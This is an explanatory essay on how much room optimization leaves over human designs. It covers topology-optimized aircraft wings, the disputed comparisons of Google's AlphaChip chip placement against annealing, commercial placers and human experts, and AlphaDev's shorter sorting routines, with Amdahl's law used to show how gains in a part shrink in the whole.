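Walker (2015), in *Topology Optimization of an Aircraft Wing*, redesigned the wing of the RV-4, a small aircraft that owners build from kits. Topology optimization made each rib 18.5% lighter, but the ribs were only a fifth of the wing's mass, so the wing became 3.7% lighter. Walker then let the program change the thickness of the spars and skin too, and built the fuel tank into the structure. The saving rose to 10.8% of the wing's mass, with about the same peak stress and less than half the displacement. Walker printed models of this version in plastic and aluminium, but the structural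 comparisons came from simulation. The baseline used ordinary aluminium sheet, which suits a kit aircraft because it is cheap and easy to work with, and a printed wing loses that advantage.

*Topology Optimization of Leg Structures for Construction Robots* (2025) shows the same dilution. The upper segment of a robot's leg became 19.45% lighter, going from 17.17 to 13.83 kg, but the whole leg became only 7.92% lighter. These figures describe the design after engineers had to smooth the program's irregular shape and make it symmetrical. The masses come from design software, which can calculate a part's mass accurately but can't show that the part survives use.

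Commercial claims are harder to assess. CompositesWorld reports that Airbus used software from Altair for topology optimization on the A350's rear fuselage, wingbox and flap supports. It lists "common results" of 30% less weight, 30% better performance and 50% lower cost, without linking them to a particular part or baseline. These look like a software vendor's typical figures and don't show how much lighter the A350 became. The article's other example, a 35% cut in the mass of two wind turbine components, comes from the website of a firm that sells such work.

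NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center makes even larger claims for one-off spacecraft parts. McClelland (2022) describes a process there called Evolved Structures, in which software generates a part from its requirements and machines make it directly from the computer model. He reports more than three times the structural performance and less than a tenth of the development time and cost. In slides presented in 2023, NASA gave a range of two to four times and said that tests had demonstrated the process and missions were adopting it. An undated NASA page, *Generative Design*, also gives the threefold figure. "Performance" here covers mass, stiffness and strength, so tripling it need not mean cutting the weight to a third.

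Like the ST5 antenna, these are one-off designs without a mature baseline. The shorter schedule is a saving in effort and may be what NASA values most, since McClelland puts the James Webb Space Telescope's cost at $1.7 million per kilogram.

### A wing of a billion cells

An airliner wing is a much more mature design than any of these parts. Early attempts to apply topology optimization to a wing's whole interior were limited by coarse cells. *TopWing*, a set of slides by Aage, Sigmund and colleagues from the Technical University of Denmark, shows a 2014 example with 150,000 cells, the largest about 10 cm across. The result looked nothing like the usual arrangement of ribs and spars (the beams that run along a wing). Its designers thought they had either left some physics or loads out of their model or found a promising new kind of structure.

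Aage and colleagues suspected that the cells were too large, which they called the "Duplo problem" after the oversized toy bricks. They filled the Common Research Model's wing, about 28 metres long, with 1.08 billion cells no more than 0.8 cm across. The optimization took one to five days on 8,000 processor cores and solved the displacement equations 400 to 1,200 times.

At this resolution, ribs and spars appeared. The program could have put material anywhere inside the wing, yet it recovered part of the layout engineers already used. It also produced finer details that reminded the researchers of the bone inside a bird's beak. The group's paper, *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), estimates that the design is 2–5% lighter than current wings and would save 40–200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *【工学】スーパーコンピューターを利用した構造設計を航空機の翼に応用する*,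 puts the weight saving at 200–500 kg per wing and notes that nobody could yet manufacture the design.

Both ends of that range imply a wing structure of about ten tonnes. An airliner the size of a 777 can weigh around 250 tonnes at takeoff, so taking even 500 kg off each wing would make it only 0.4% lighter.

The 2–5% estimate is not a safe lower bound on the headroom. The slides list effects the model left out, including buckling, vibration and changes in air load as the wing bends. Buckling is especially important because thin panels under compression can fold long before the metal reaches its strength limit, and real wings carry stiffeners to prevent this. *Simultaneous shape and topology optimization of wings* (Høghøj, Conlan-Smith and colleagues, 2022) explains that topology optimization can't yet handle buckling in problems of this size. The largest three-dimensional example it cites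 had two million unknowns, while a model with a billion cells has about three billion.

The slides also use only three load cases: two cruise conditions and the weight of the engine. Aage and colleagues expected an industrial version to check the design against more than 100 load situations, add any it failed and run the optimization again. Meeting these requirements would probably use up some of the 2–5%, and possibly all of it. But the model also left out materials that are stiffer in one direction than another, such as the composites in the A350, which might offer further savings. According to the slides, industry would use the method "in a few decades".

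### Changing the whole aircraft

All of those cells lay inside an outer shape that people had fixed. Høghøj and colleagues optimized the outer shape and the internal structure together for the wings of small aircraft. Their program could change the wing's twist and its width from front to back, along with 27 million densities that determined the structure inside. The resulting internal layout, a mixture of struts and trusses, depended on how much the outer shape could change. They minimized the drag that comes from producing lift, and their airflow model left out friction, so the result is only a step towards designing a complete wing.

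van den Brink, Koenis and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Optimization for Aircraft Applications Using Hybrid and Multi-Material Methods*, apply the method to entire aircraft. They compare a battery-powered version of the ATR-42, a conventional regional airliner, with designs whose wings and body blend together. Their cells measure 5 to 20 cm, which is enough to show the main paths that loads take through the structure. For example, putting the batteries in the fuselage and the lift on the wings sends a large load through the joint between them. They describe the study as a first step towards lightweight electric aircraft.

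The researchers still made the largest choice in this work by supplying the blended shapes, which the program then filled in. The same is true of *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of a Truss-Braced-Wing Aircraft*, which refines an airliner with struts supporting its wings. New configurations also have less engineering history, so improving an early version doesn't show how much conventional aircraft can still improve.

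### Whether gains grow with freedom

The cases don't line up by freedom:

| What could change | Case | Gain in the part | Gain in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour of the wing | Common Research Model, one condition | 8.5% less drag | 5.6% less drag with the rest of the aircraft |
| Material in the ribs | RV-4 | 18.5% lighter | Wing 3.7% lighter |
| Material in one leg segment | Construction robot | 19.45% lighter | Leg 7.92% lighter |
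| Material within the old outline | GE bracket | 84% lighter | About 0.03% of a GEnx engine |
| Material throughout the wing | Billion-cell wing | 2–5% lighter | At most about 0.4% of an aircraft |

The first row is a drag reduction and the others are weight savings, so they are not strictly comparable. But even among the weight savings, the program with by far the most variables produced the smallest saving in its part. Similarly, Gameiro (2023) allowed the twist, width, sweep, upward angle and cross-section of an existing drone's wing to change and reduced its drag by 4.5%, which is less than the reduction for the Common Research Model with its outline fixed.

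Differences between the baselines probably explain much of this. GE knew its bracket was heavier than it needed to be, while airliner wings have been refined for decades because every extra kilogram adds to the fuel bill. Measuring the effect of design freedom alone requires a constant baseline. Lyu and colleagues had one in their trials with 18, 192 and 720 control points, where the gain grew with freedom but soon levelled off. Walker's wing study came close to having one, and the saving almost tripled when the spars, skin and tank could be changed as well as the ribs. Lyu and colleagues' extra control points gave the program finer control over a surface it could already change, whereas Walker allowed changes to parts of the wing that had been fixed.

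## AI chip floorplanning and what makes a comparison fair

Several research groups could optimize the Common Research Model because NASA had published its shape, but chip makers keep their designs secret. In 2021 researchers at Google claimed that a machine-learning program could lay out parts of a chip at least as well as human experts, but almost all the chips, the experts' layouts and the detailed measurements were private. Other researchers have since tested the program on public designs, with much less favourable results. In arguing over those tests, researchers have identified many of the ways a comparison between an optimizer and its baseline can mislead.

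### Macro placement

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block may hold a few hundred macros, which are large components of fixed shape such as memories, and a hundred thousand to several million standard cells. A netlist records which components the wires must connect. In macro placement, a person or program chooses positions for the macros so that they don't overlap and other software can fit in the standard cells and route the wires.

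Long wires tend to use more power and delay signals. Nobody knows the exact routes until the end of a slow process, so placement programs rely on a quick estimate called half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of pins that need connecting, it is

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y).

A net with pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) has an estimated wire length of 3 + 5 = 8, the width plus the height of the smallest box around the pins. The program adds up these lengths for the whole netlist.

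People have been writing placement programs for more than half a century. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) traces the main methods. Simulated annealing dominated until the mid-1990s. For about the next ten years, the leading programs repeatedly split the netlist into weakly connected parts. Since the 2000s, analytical methods, which move many components at once, have done best on large public test cases. RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), is an analytical program that treats components as electric charges and spreads them apart. So the tools are mature, but each new block is a one-off design, as each spacecraft antenna was.

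### How AlphaChip places macros

Google's method, which the company later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. The program first lays a grid over the block and groups the standard cells into clusters. A neural network then chooses a grid cell for one macro after another, taking account of the netlist and the macros already in place. When all the macros are down, a simple physical model that treats wires as springs finds positions for the clusters. The program can then calculate a proxy, a cheap score that stands in for the chip's eventual performance:

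proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The wirelength term is a scaled version of the estimate above. Density measures how crowded the layout is, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost.

For one AlphaChip layout of BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores and 220 macros, the three terms were 0.066, 0.755 and 1.053. The last two are weighted by half, so the proxy cost was 0.066 + 0.378 + 0.527, or about 0.970. Wirelength contributed only 7% of the total, so a program can lower this score a lot without shortening the wires.

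Google's engineers normally train the network on earlier blocks first, which they call pre-training, and then train it further on the new block. Pre-training is meant to be the method's main advantage over annealing.

### What Google reported

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini et al., *Nature*, 2021) claimed that its method produced usable floorplans in under six hours, whereas the strongest baseline took human experts months. The paper reported power, timing and area at least comparable to the experts' results on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It also claimed that the method beat simulated annealing and RePlAce. The six hours didn't include the network's earlier training on 20 other blocks.

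Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that Google used the method in three later TPU generations, and that with each one it placed a larger share of the layout and outperformed the company's engineers by a wider margin. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the program placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human experts did, and 25 blocks of Trillium, the sixth generation, with 6.2% less.

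These human layouts may be the most mature baseline in the dispute, since one team had worked on successive generations of similar chips. If the 6.2% figure is accurate and the layouts were equally good in other respects, Google's engineers had left room to shorten the wiring by at least that much. But nobody outside the company can check either condition, and wire length is only one measure of a layout's quality.

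Google also ran a blind comparison in May 2020, described in a footnote in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial placers. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on four, and it beat another on 15 and lost on one. The remaining blocks were ties.

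Ranking layouts by final quality without knowing which method produced them is a good way to run such a test. But an engineer might still have recognized his or her own layout, and Google has not published the measurements. Goldie and colleagues explain that software licences forbid public comparisons with the commercial tools, but Google could still publish its method's results on public circuits under those licences.

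### The first tests with stronger baselines

Doubts began inside Google. Some of its researchers, with outside co-authors, wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, which the company declined to publish in 2022. The paper's tests used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. Markov (2024) summarizes the findings in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

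The earlier annealing program could swap, shift or mirror macros. The group added two more kinds of move, gave the program a better starting layout, and allowed annealing and reinforcement learning the same amount of computing. Annealing then usually achieved a better proxy cost in less time. On one of the IBM circuits, AlphaChip's wirelength was 60% longer than RePlAce's (44.1 units against 27.5). Markov attributes this largely to the grid, which forced small macros apart. AlphaChip had less design freedom than RePlAce, which can put a macro anywhere.

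Goldie and colleagues reject these results. An internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the paper's conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee simple scripts that produced much better results for AlphaChip than the paper reported, good enough to beat the improved annealing. The TPU half of the evidence is as hard to check as Google's own claims.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD tried to settle the matter publicly in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had released some of its code, but two important parts were available only as programs without readable source code, so the team worked out what they did and rewrote them. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that human experts and simulated annealing did better than Google's method in most of the team's tests. The article also quoted Goldie and Mirhoseini's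 objection that the team had tested a network that had not been trained on any chips beforehand.

### The updated assessment

Cheng, Kahng and their UCSD colleagues answered with a much larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. It used the pre-trained network that Google had released the year before, and covered three open-source processors, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot and MemPool Group (324 macros), in 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm technology. Commercial software placed the standard cells and routed the wires for every layout, so the results describe completed layouts rather than estimates.

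They also improved the annealing program again. It runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses them nine times to compare scores, each time replacing the other layouts with copies of the eight best. This version found layouts with up to 26% lower proxy cost than the team's earlier one, using a quarter as many processors.

The results for BlackParrot in 45 nm technology, in order of proxy cost, were:

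| Placer | Proxy cost | Routed wire (million µm) | Power (mW) | Latest signal past its deadline (ps) | Total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 205 | 1,203 |
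| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | 322 |

The last two columns describe timing. A signal has to reach its destination before the next clock tick, and total lateness is the sum of the amounts by which signals miss this deadline. Engineers call the two measures worst negative slack and total negative slack.

The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Its wirelength term was lower than AlphaChip's (0.054 against 0.066), but its density and congestion terms, which account for most of the score, were much higher. The routing software still found a valid route for every wire in both layouts, so AlphaChip's lower density and congestion improved its score without any visible benefit in the completed layout.

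Cadence's layout had 30% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 3% less power. The cells and macros also use power, and they are much the same wherever they are placed. At that ratio, the 6.2% saving in wire that Google reported for Trillium would reduce a block's power by about 0.6%. But the ratio varies, and on MemPool Group in the same technology, Cadence's layout had 8.5% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 3.6% less power.

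The effect on speed can be larger. BlackParrot's clock was supposed to tick every 1,300 picoseconds. Allowing enough time for the latest signal would lengthen this to 1,530 for AlphaChip's layout and 1,397 for the human one, which could then run about 9.5% faster. (This is a rough conversion, since engineers would normally try to repair the slow paths first.)

AlphaChip also needed far more computing. It used 21,507 processor-hours on this circuit, while annealing used 896 and Cadence's placer used 2.64. These figures count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, following the convention in Google's paper. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the computing would cost roughly $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing. The human experts took less than 12 hours for each design.

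AlphaChip did better in some comparisons. Its layouts of Ariane used 14% less wire than the human experts' layouts in 7 nm technology and 4% less in 12 nm. Its layout of BlackParrot in 45 nm had half the total lateness of the one made by simulated annealing, and it had less total lateness than Cadence's placer in three of the nine cases. But the human layouts had less total lateness on every circuit and in every technology.

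### Noise and the proxy

Some of AlphaChip's timing wins could be luck. Cheng and colleagues count six of nine cases in which it had less total lateness than annealing, although their main table supports at most five. One of those wins was on Ariane in 7 nm technology, where AlphaChip's total was 105 ns and annealing's was 141 ns. But when the team ran annealing with ten random seeds, 141 ns was the worst result, and the average was 94 ns, which is better than AlphaChip's single run.

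AlphaChip varied even more from run to run. The team trained it from scratch nine times on the same circuit, and total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 ns. Three runs with identical settings and the same seed gave 164, 228 and 355 ns. Some training runs failed completely where an identical one had succeeded. Wirelength was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.5% of the average, so a single run gives a useful estimate of wirelength but very little information about timing. The team didn't repeat these runs with the pre-trained version, so nobody knows how much its timing results vary.

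Neither program optimized timing directly, because the proxy cost contains no timing term. To test how well the proxy cost predicts the final result, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with proxy costs below 1.0 and compared the layouts' ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measurement. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total lateness. With no ties, a correlation of 0.40 means that the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order. At 0.09 the share is 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

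Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this test for including only low proxy costs. That criticism is fair, because a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrow range. A bad proxy cost may well identify a bad layout, but an optimizer spends the later part of its run choosing between layouts that already score well, and in that range a better score barely predicted timing. They also note that the correlations were positive, and that a noisy target can still be worth optimizing, as when a language model learns by predicting the next word. These arguments are more convincing for wirelength than for timing.

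### Objections and replies

Goldie and colleagues wrote their critique before the updated assessment appeared, and most of it concerns the 2023 tests. Cheng and colleagues answered the main objections by changing the experiment:

| Objection to the 2023 tests | Change in the updated assessment |
|---|---|
| The network had no pre-training | Tests of Google's pre-trained network, and of networks the team pre-trained itself |
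| 26 programs gathered training experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors did the training instead of 16 | 256 programs gathering experience, still with 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | Twice as many training rounds, and repeat attempts when a run failed |
| The 45 nm and 12 nm circuits were out of date | New tests in a public 7 nm technology and on Google's own 7 nm version of Ariane |
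| The team had rewritten parts of the method | Final proxy costs calculated with Google's program |
| The commercial placer was newer than Google's method | Extra tests with older versions, including one from 2019 |

The first objection was partly right. Pre-training cut the length of AlphaChip's wiring on BlackParrot from 47.8 to 33.2 million µm, so the 2023 tests had understated what the method could do on a large circuit. With pre-training, the program could also handle an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, on which training from scratch had failed. On the ordinary Ariane in 45 nm technology, however, the pre-trained network used 7% more wire than the untrained one. Pre-training also saved little time on Ariane, whereas Google had reported that an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

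Pre-training may work better at Google than it did in these tests. The released network was pre-trained on TPU blocks but was tested here on general-purpose processors. Google pre-trains on each TPU generation before working on the next, so its training examples are more closely related to the chip being designed. Cheng and colleagues tried to imitate this by pre-training a network on shifted and mirrored versions of Ariane, then testing it on the original. Their network produced worse proxy costs than Google's. But slightly altered copies of one circuit are a poor substitute for 20 different blocks, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage on TPUs.

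The objection about computing power is weaker. In follow-up work, Google had recommended eight graphics processors with the same batch size that the UCSD team used, and found that using more programs to gather experience sped up training but did not improve the final layout. The team's runs therefore took longer than Google's would have, but should have produced layouts about as good. When the team trained Google's released network further on Google's version of Ariane, it reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than Google's published 0.787. This result is good evidence that the team ran the program properly.

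On the same circuit, annealing reached 0.750 and needed 14% less estimated wire than AlphaChip. Cadence's placer needed 21% less. The public data for this circuit lack the timing information needed for a complete test, so the comparison stops at estimated wire. The other 7 nm tests continue through routing, but they use an academic model of the process, not a manufacturer's.

Goldie and colleagues were especially critical of the comparison with commercial software, which they thought might have built on their ideas. But the 2019 version of Cadence's placer, released before they had published anything, produced a layout for Ariane in 7 nm technology with 13% less wire than AlphaChip's.

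The new tests supported Google on the role of initial positions from commercial software. Its engineers had used these positions to group the standard cells, a step that the Nature paper did not mention. In 2023 the UCSD team found that the positions could reduce wire length by up to 10%, which suggested that the commercial software had contributed to Google's results. Goldie and colleagues reported that grouping the cells without them made no real difference on a TPU block. The updated assessment also found no benefit from them on the 7 nm Ariane.

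The journal paper covers only the claims Google made in 2021, which is reasonable for judging the original method, but its results don't show how well the current version of AlphaChip performs. Google now recommends positioning the standard cells with DREAMPlace, a faster relative of RePlAce, instead of the old spring model. Cheng and colleagues ran this version on three circuits, but they left the results out of the final paper on its reviewers' recommendation and put them online.

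### What remains private

The public tests can't show whether AlphaChip beat Google's engineers on TPUs. That comparison would require the blocks, the human layouts, the time spent on each and the final measurements, and Google has released none of these for the chips it manufactured. The 3.2% and 6.2% savings could both be real even if AlphaChip does badly on BlackParrot, because the circuits and the competing engineers are different.

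Markov suggests that Google might have used its own method for the sake of using it, on blocks where a slightly worse layout would do no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project, and say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Their account is plausible, but adoption shows only that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, not that annealing or a commercial placer would have done worse. The same is true of MediaTek, a chip company that says it has extended AlphaChip for its own products but has not published a comparison.

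Google could narrow the question without releasing any TPU designs by publishing its own results on public circuits. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* (2024) reports that the magazine asked for such results and didn't get them. Patrick Madden, who has charted the performance of placement programs for more than 20 years, told the magazine that, based on the UCSD team's results, Google's method needed on average 35% more wire than RePlAce on 18 chips. The gap depends heavily on the circuit. On MemPool Group in 45 nm technology, the pre-trained AlphaChip used slightly less wire than RePlAce.

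Google says a second team within the company reproduced the Nature results before releasing the code. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

### The journals and the lawsuit

Markov also alleged selective reporting and other questionable practices in the Nature paper, partly citing *Stronger Baselines*. Goldie and colleagues replied that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. ACM, which published Markov's article, later attached an expression of concern about its content and the transparency of its disclosures. The notice was still there in 2026 and described an investigation in progress. The notice doesn't affect the UCSD measurements, which are based on separate data.

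Nature added a warning to Google's paper in September 2023 and removed it a year later, when it published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor as finding that little needed correcting. Andrew Kahng, who leads the UCSD work with Chung-Kuan Cheng, reviewed the paper for Nature and wrote an enthusiastic accompanying commentary, which he retracted in 2023. Kahng, the main outside critic, also helped create RePlAce, a competing method.

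Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, lost his job at Google in 2022 and sued for wrongful termination, alleging that the company had misrepresented the research. The judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case, but that ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true or how well AlphaChip works.

### Current placers and human experts

Whether reinforcement learning is better than annealing matters to people who develop optimizers. For headroom, it matters only whether any program can improve on the human design. The commercial placer is therefore a more useful guide than AlphaChip in the updated assessment. It produced layouts with less wire than the human experts' in all nine cases:

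| Circuit | 45 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 13% less wire | 19% less | 29% less |
| BlackParrot | 11% less | 7% less | 6% less |
| MemPool Group | 4% less | 8% less | 5% less |

The experts' layouts could have used much less wire, especially on the smallest circuit. But they had less total lateness than the automated ones in seven of the nine cases, including all three versions of Ariane. The experts may have chosen longer wires in some places so that the most urgent signals would arrive on time. Power differed by less than 3% wherever it could be compared, and the human layout used less on two versions of Ariane.

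The placer won on all the main measures only on MemPool Group in 45 nm technology. It used 4.4% less wire, 2.0% less power and 0.8% less area for standard cells, and reduced total lateness from 12 ns to 1 ns. This is the study's clearest evidence of an improvement that made no other main measure worse. The improvement is small, and the human layout was not a mature design, since the experts had spent less than 12 hours on it. Google's engineers reportedly spent months on theirs. The Cadence results are therefore better evidence of the headroom in quick professional work than of the headroom left after a long effort.

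Learning methods have not displaced the older ones since AlphaChip appeared. Researchers have proposed many variations on reinforcement learning for this task, but Cheng and colleagues complain that most of the papers use circuits from old design contests and stop before routing. Markov cites a 2024 Chinese study that compared seven methods on 20 circuits, seven of which contained macros. The learning methods produced worse final results than RePlAce, DREAMPlace and a program that automatically tunes DREAMPlace's settings. In 2026 Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of chip design had not really worked. Synopsys sells those core algorithms, but it would also have had a strong reason to adopt a better one.

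### What a fair comparison needs

Five requirements come out of this dispute:

- **A strong baseline.** The older method should get the same care as the new one. Two extra moves and a better starting layout were enough to change how annealing compared with AlphaChip. A human baseline also needs a record of who made it and how long they took.
- **Equal computing.** Either both programs get the same budget, or the report shows how each one's result improves as the budget grows. Training on earlier designs belongs in the total, though a company that reuses the network many times can fairly divide the cost between them.
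- **Final measurements.** The comparison should use the properties that engineers care about, measured after routing. The Nature paper reported its main results at an earlier stage, and gave only proxy costs for annealing.
- **Public cases.** Other people need the circuits, the settings and the layouts. Private designs can add evidence about real products, but they can't replace cases that outsiders can run.
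- **Independent runs.** Several runs with different seeds show how much of a difference is chance, and people with no stake in the outcome should be able to repeat them.

The updated assessment comes closer to meeting these than anything Google has published. But it conceals the actual values in its 12 nm results to protect the manufacturer's data, and most of its comparisons rest on one run per method. Outside groups have repeated the annealing runs, but not the AlphaChip runs, which need far more computing. The methods also used unequal amounts of computing, which weakens a comparison most when the method that used more wins. The inequality favoured AlphaChip, which used 24 times as much as annealing on BlackParrot.

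## Machine-discovered sorting routines and how a gain shrinks in the whole program

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaDev, a program trained by reinforcement learning, had found faster ways to sort very short lists. Unlike Google's chip layouts, these routines are public, and they are short enough that other researchers could time them directly and, for the shortest lists, check every possible alternative. The results show how much constantly used code could still be improved, and that a large gain in a small routine can speed up the whole program only slightly.

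### Why sorting programs call tiny routines

A general sorting program such as quicksort picks one item, moves the smaller items to one side of it and the larger ones to the other, then does the same on each side. A long list soon breaks into many short pieces. Dividing a piece of three items takes more work than sorting it directly, so programming libraries have small routines for pieces of exactly three, four or five items.

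A simple sorting routine compares two items, swaps them if they are in the wrong order and moves on to the next pair. This is slow on random data because the processor predicts the result of each comparison and starts on the next instructions before the comparison finishes. When the prediction is wrong, it has to discard that work. Branchless code avoids the prediction by using conditional moves, which copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. The processor then runs the same instructions whatever the data.

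A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that sorts every possible input. Three items need three steps, four need five and five need nine. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proves that long-known networks for 11 and 12 items, with 35 and 39 steps, use the fewest possible, so those human designs had no headroom in the number of steps. AlphaDev tried to reduce the machine instructions that carry out each step.

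### Writing a program as a game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned programming into a single-player game in which AlphaDev adds one instruction per turn, such as a comparison or a conditional move. The game runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists and records the contents of memory and of the registers, the processor's small storage slots. A neural network uses this record and the program so far to predict which instructions are worth trying and how good the finished program will be. AlphaDev then uses a tree search to explore several continuations before choosing one. DeepMind had used the same approach in AlphaZero, its system for chess and Go.

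The reward depends on how many items the routine puts in the right place and on its speed. A routine that only compares and moves items treats the list 5, 9, 7 like 1, 3, 2, so 13 test lists cover every case for three items, including ties, and passing them all proves the routine correct.

The team used the instruction count as a proxy for speed in routines that sort a fixed number of items. It measured running times for routines with branches, using ten machines during training and 100 afterwards. Timing every candidate would have taken too long, so the network also learned to predict running times, and the team measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs. Training took at most two days.

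### The missing instruction

A compare-and-swap step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three items takes three of these steps, or 12 instructions, plus six to load and store the items, for a total of 18. AlphaDev's routine has 17. The table below follows the code in Justine (2023), *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*. A, B and C are the items, and a, b, c and d are the registers.

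| Instructions | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Load A, B and C into a, b and c | |
| 4–7 | Copy b to d. Compare c with b. If c is smaller, copy c to d and then b to c | d is the smaller of B and C, and c is the larger |
| 8–11 | Copy a to b. Compare c with a. If c is smaller, copy c to b and then a to c | c is the largest of all three |
| 12 | Copy b to a | AlphaDev's routine leaves this out |
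| 13–15 | Compare b with d. If b is smaller, copy d to b. Otherwise copy d to a | a is the smallest and b is the middle item |
| 16–18 | Store a, b and c | |

The copy in instruction 12 is for the case where b is the smallest item. But if b is smaller than d, it must be A, because d is the smaller of B and C. Register a already holds A, so the copy changes nothing. If b isn't smaller than d, a later instruction overwrites a, so the copy doesn't affect the result in that case either. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) compares this shortcut to "move 37", which astonished experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

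The savings varied from task to task:

| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Three items | 18 instructions | 17 |
| Four items | 28 | 28 |
| Five items | 46 | 42 |
| Any number up to five | 115 | 63 |

The routine in the last row has 45% fewer instructions, but the version that AlphaDev optimized for speed took only 5.8% less time than the human one. Instruction count is a poor proxy for speed when code contains branches, because a given run executes only some of the instructions. Among the programs the team timed for this task, longer ones tended to be faster. In a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

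The team translated the routines for three, four and five items into C++, and the LLVM project added them to libc++, its version of the C++ standard library. These were the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade. Mankowitz and Michi report an improvement of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items. They also report a routine for hashing, which converts data into a short code used to look it up. The routine was 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in its open-source Abseil library. They give no figure for its effect on programs that use it.

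### The rule for part and whole

Suppose a routine takes up a share f of a program's running time, and a new version is s times as fast. If the old total is 1, the rest of the program still takes 1 − f and the routine now takes f/s:

new time = 1 − f + f/s.

This is known as Amdahl's law. The share of the total time saved is

whole gain = f(1 − 1/s).

The term in brackets is the fraction of the routine's own running time that is saved, so the fraction saved across the whole program is f times that term. Even reducing the routine's running time to zero would save only a fraction f of the program's total time.

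AlphaDev's two figures give an estimate of f, the share of total time spent in the small routines. If "70% faster" means 1.7 times the speed, the small routines take 41% less time (1 − 1/1.7). A 1.7% increase in overall speed saves 1.67% of the total time, so f is 1.67/41, or about 4%. If the figures mean 70% and 1.7% less time, f is 1.7/70, or about 2.4%.

The paper's supplementary tables show that the second reading is correct. On an Intel Skylake processor, the time for five items fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, a 71% saving that makes the routine 3.4 times as fast. But the 1.7% comes from a different processor. Matching each small result with the large one for the same processor and type of number gives a wider range:

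| Processor and type of number | Time saved on 5 items | Time saved on 262,144 items | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | 61.0% | 1.69% | 2.8% |
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | 70.9% | 0.97% | 1.4% |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | 73.7% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| Intel Skylake, floating-point numbers | 71.1% | −1.22% | none |

These values of f are slightly too low because the calculation applies the five-item routine's improvement to all three routines. On the ARM processor, for instance, the three-item routine saved only 51%.

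In the last row, sorting a large array became slower even though the small routines became much faster. Amdahl's law can't account for that because it assumes the rest of the program takes as long as before. But a new routine can change how the compiler arranges the surrounding code or how accurately the processor predicts which instructions come next.

The share is small partly because of how the library sorts. In Justine's simplified version, pieces of 6 to 32 items go to insertion sort, which puts each item into its place among those already sorted. Only pieces that happen to have five items or fewer reach the tiny routines.

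The gain shrinks again in a program that does more than sort. If a database spent a tenth of its time sorting large arrays, a 1.7% saving in sorting time would cut its total running time by 0.17%. Even a saving that small may be worthwhile, because Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers call these routines trillions of times a day.

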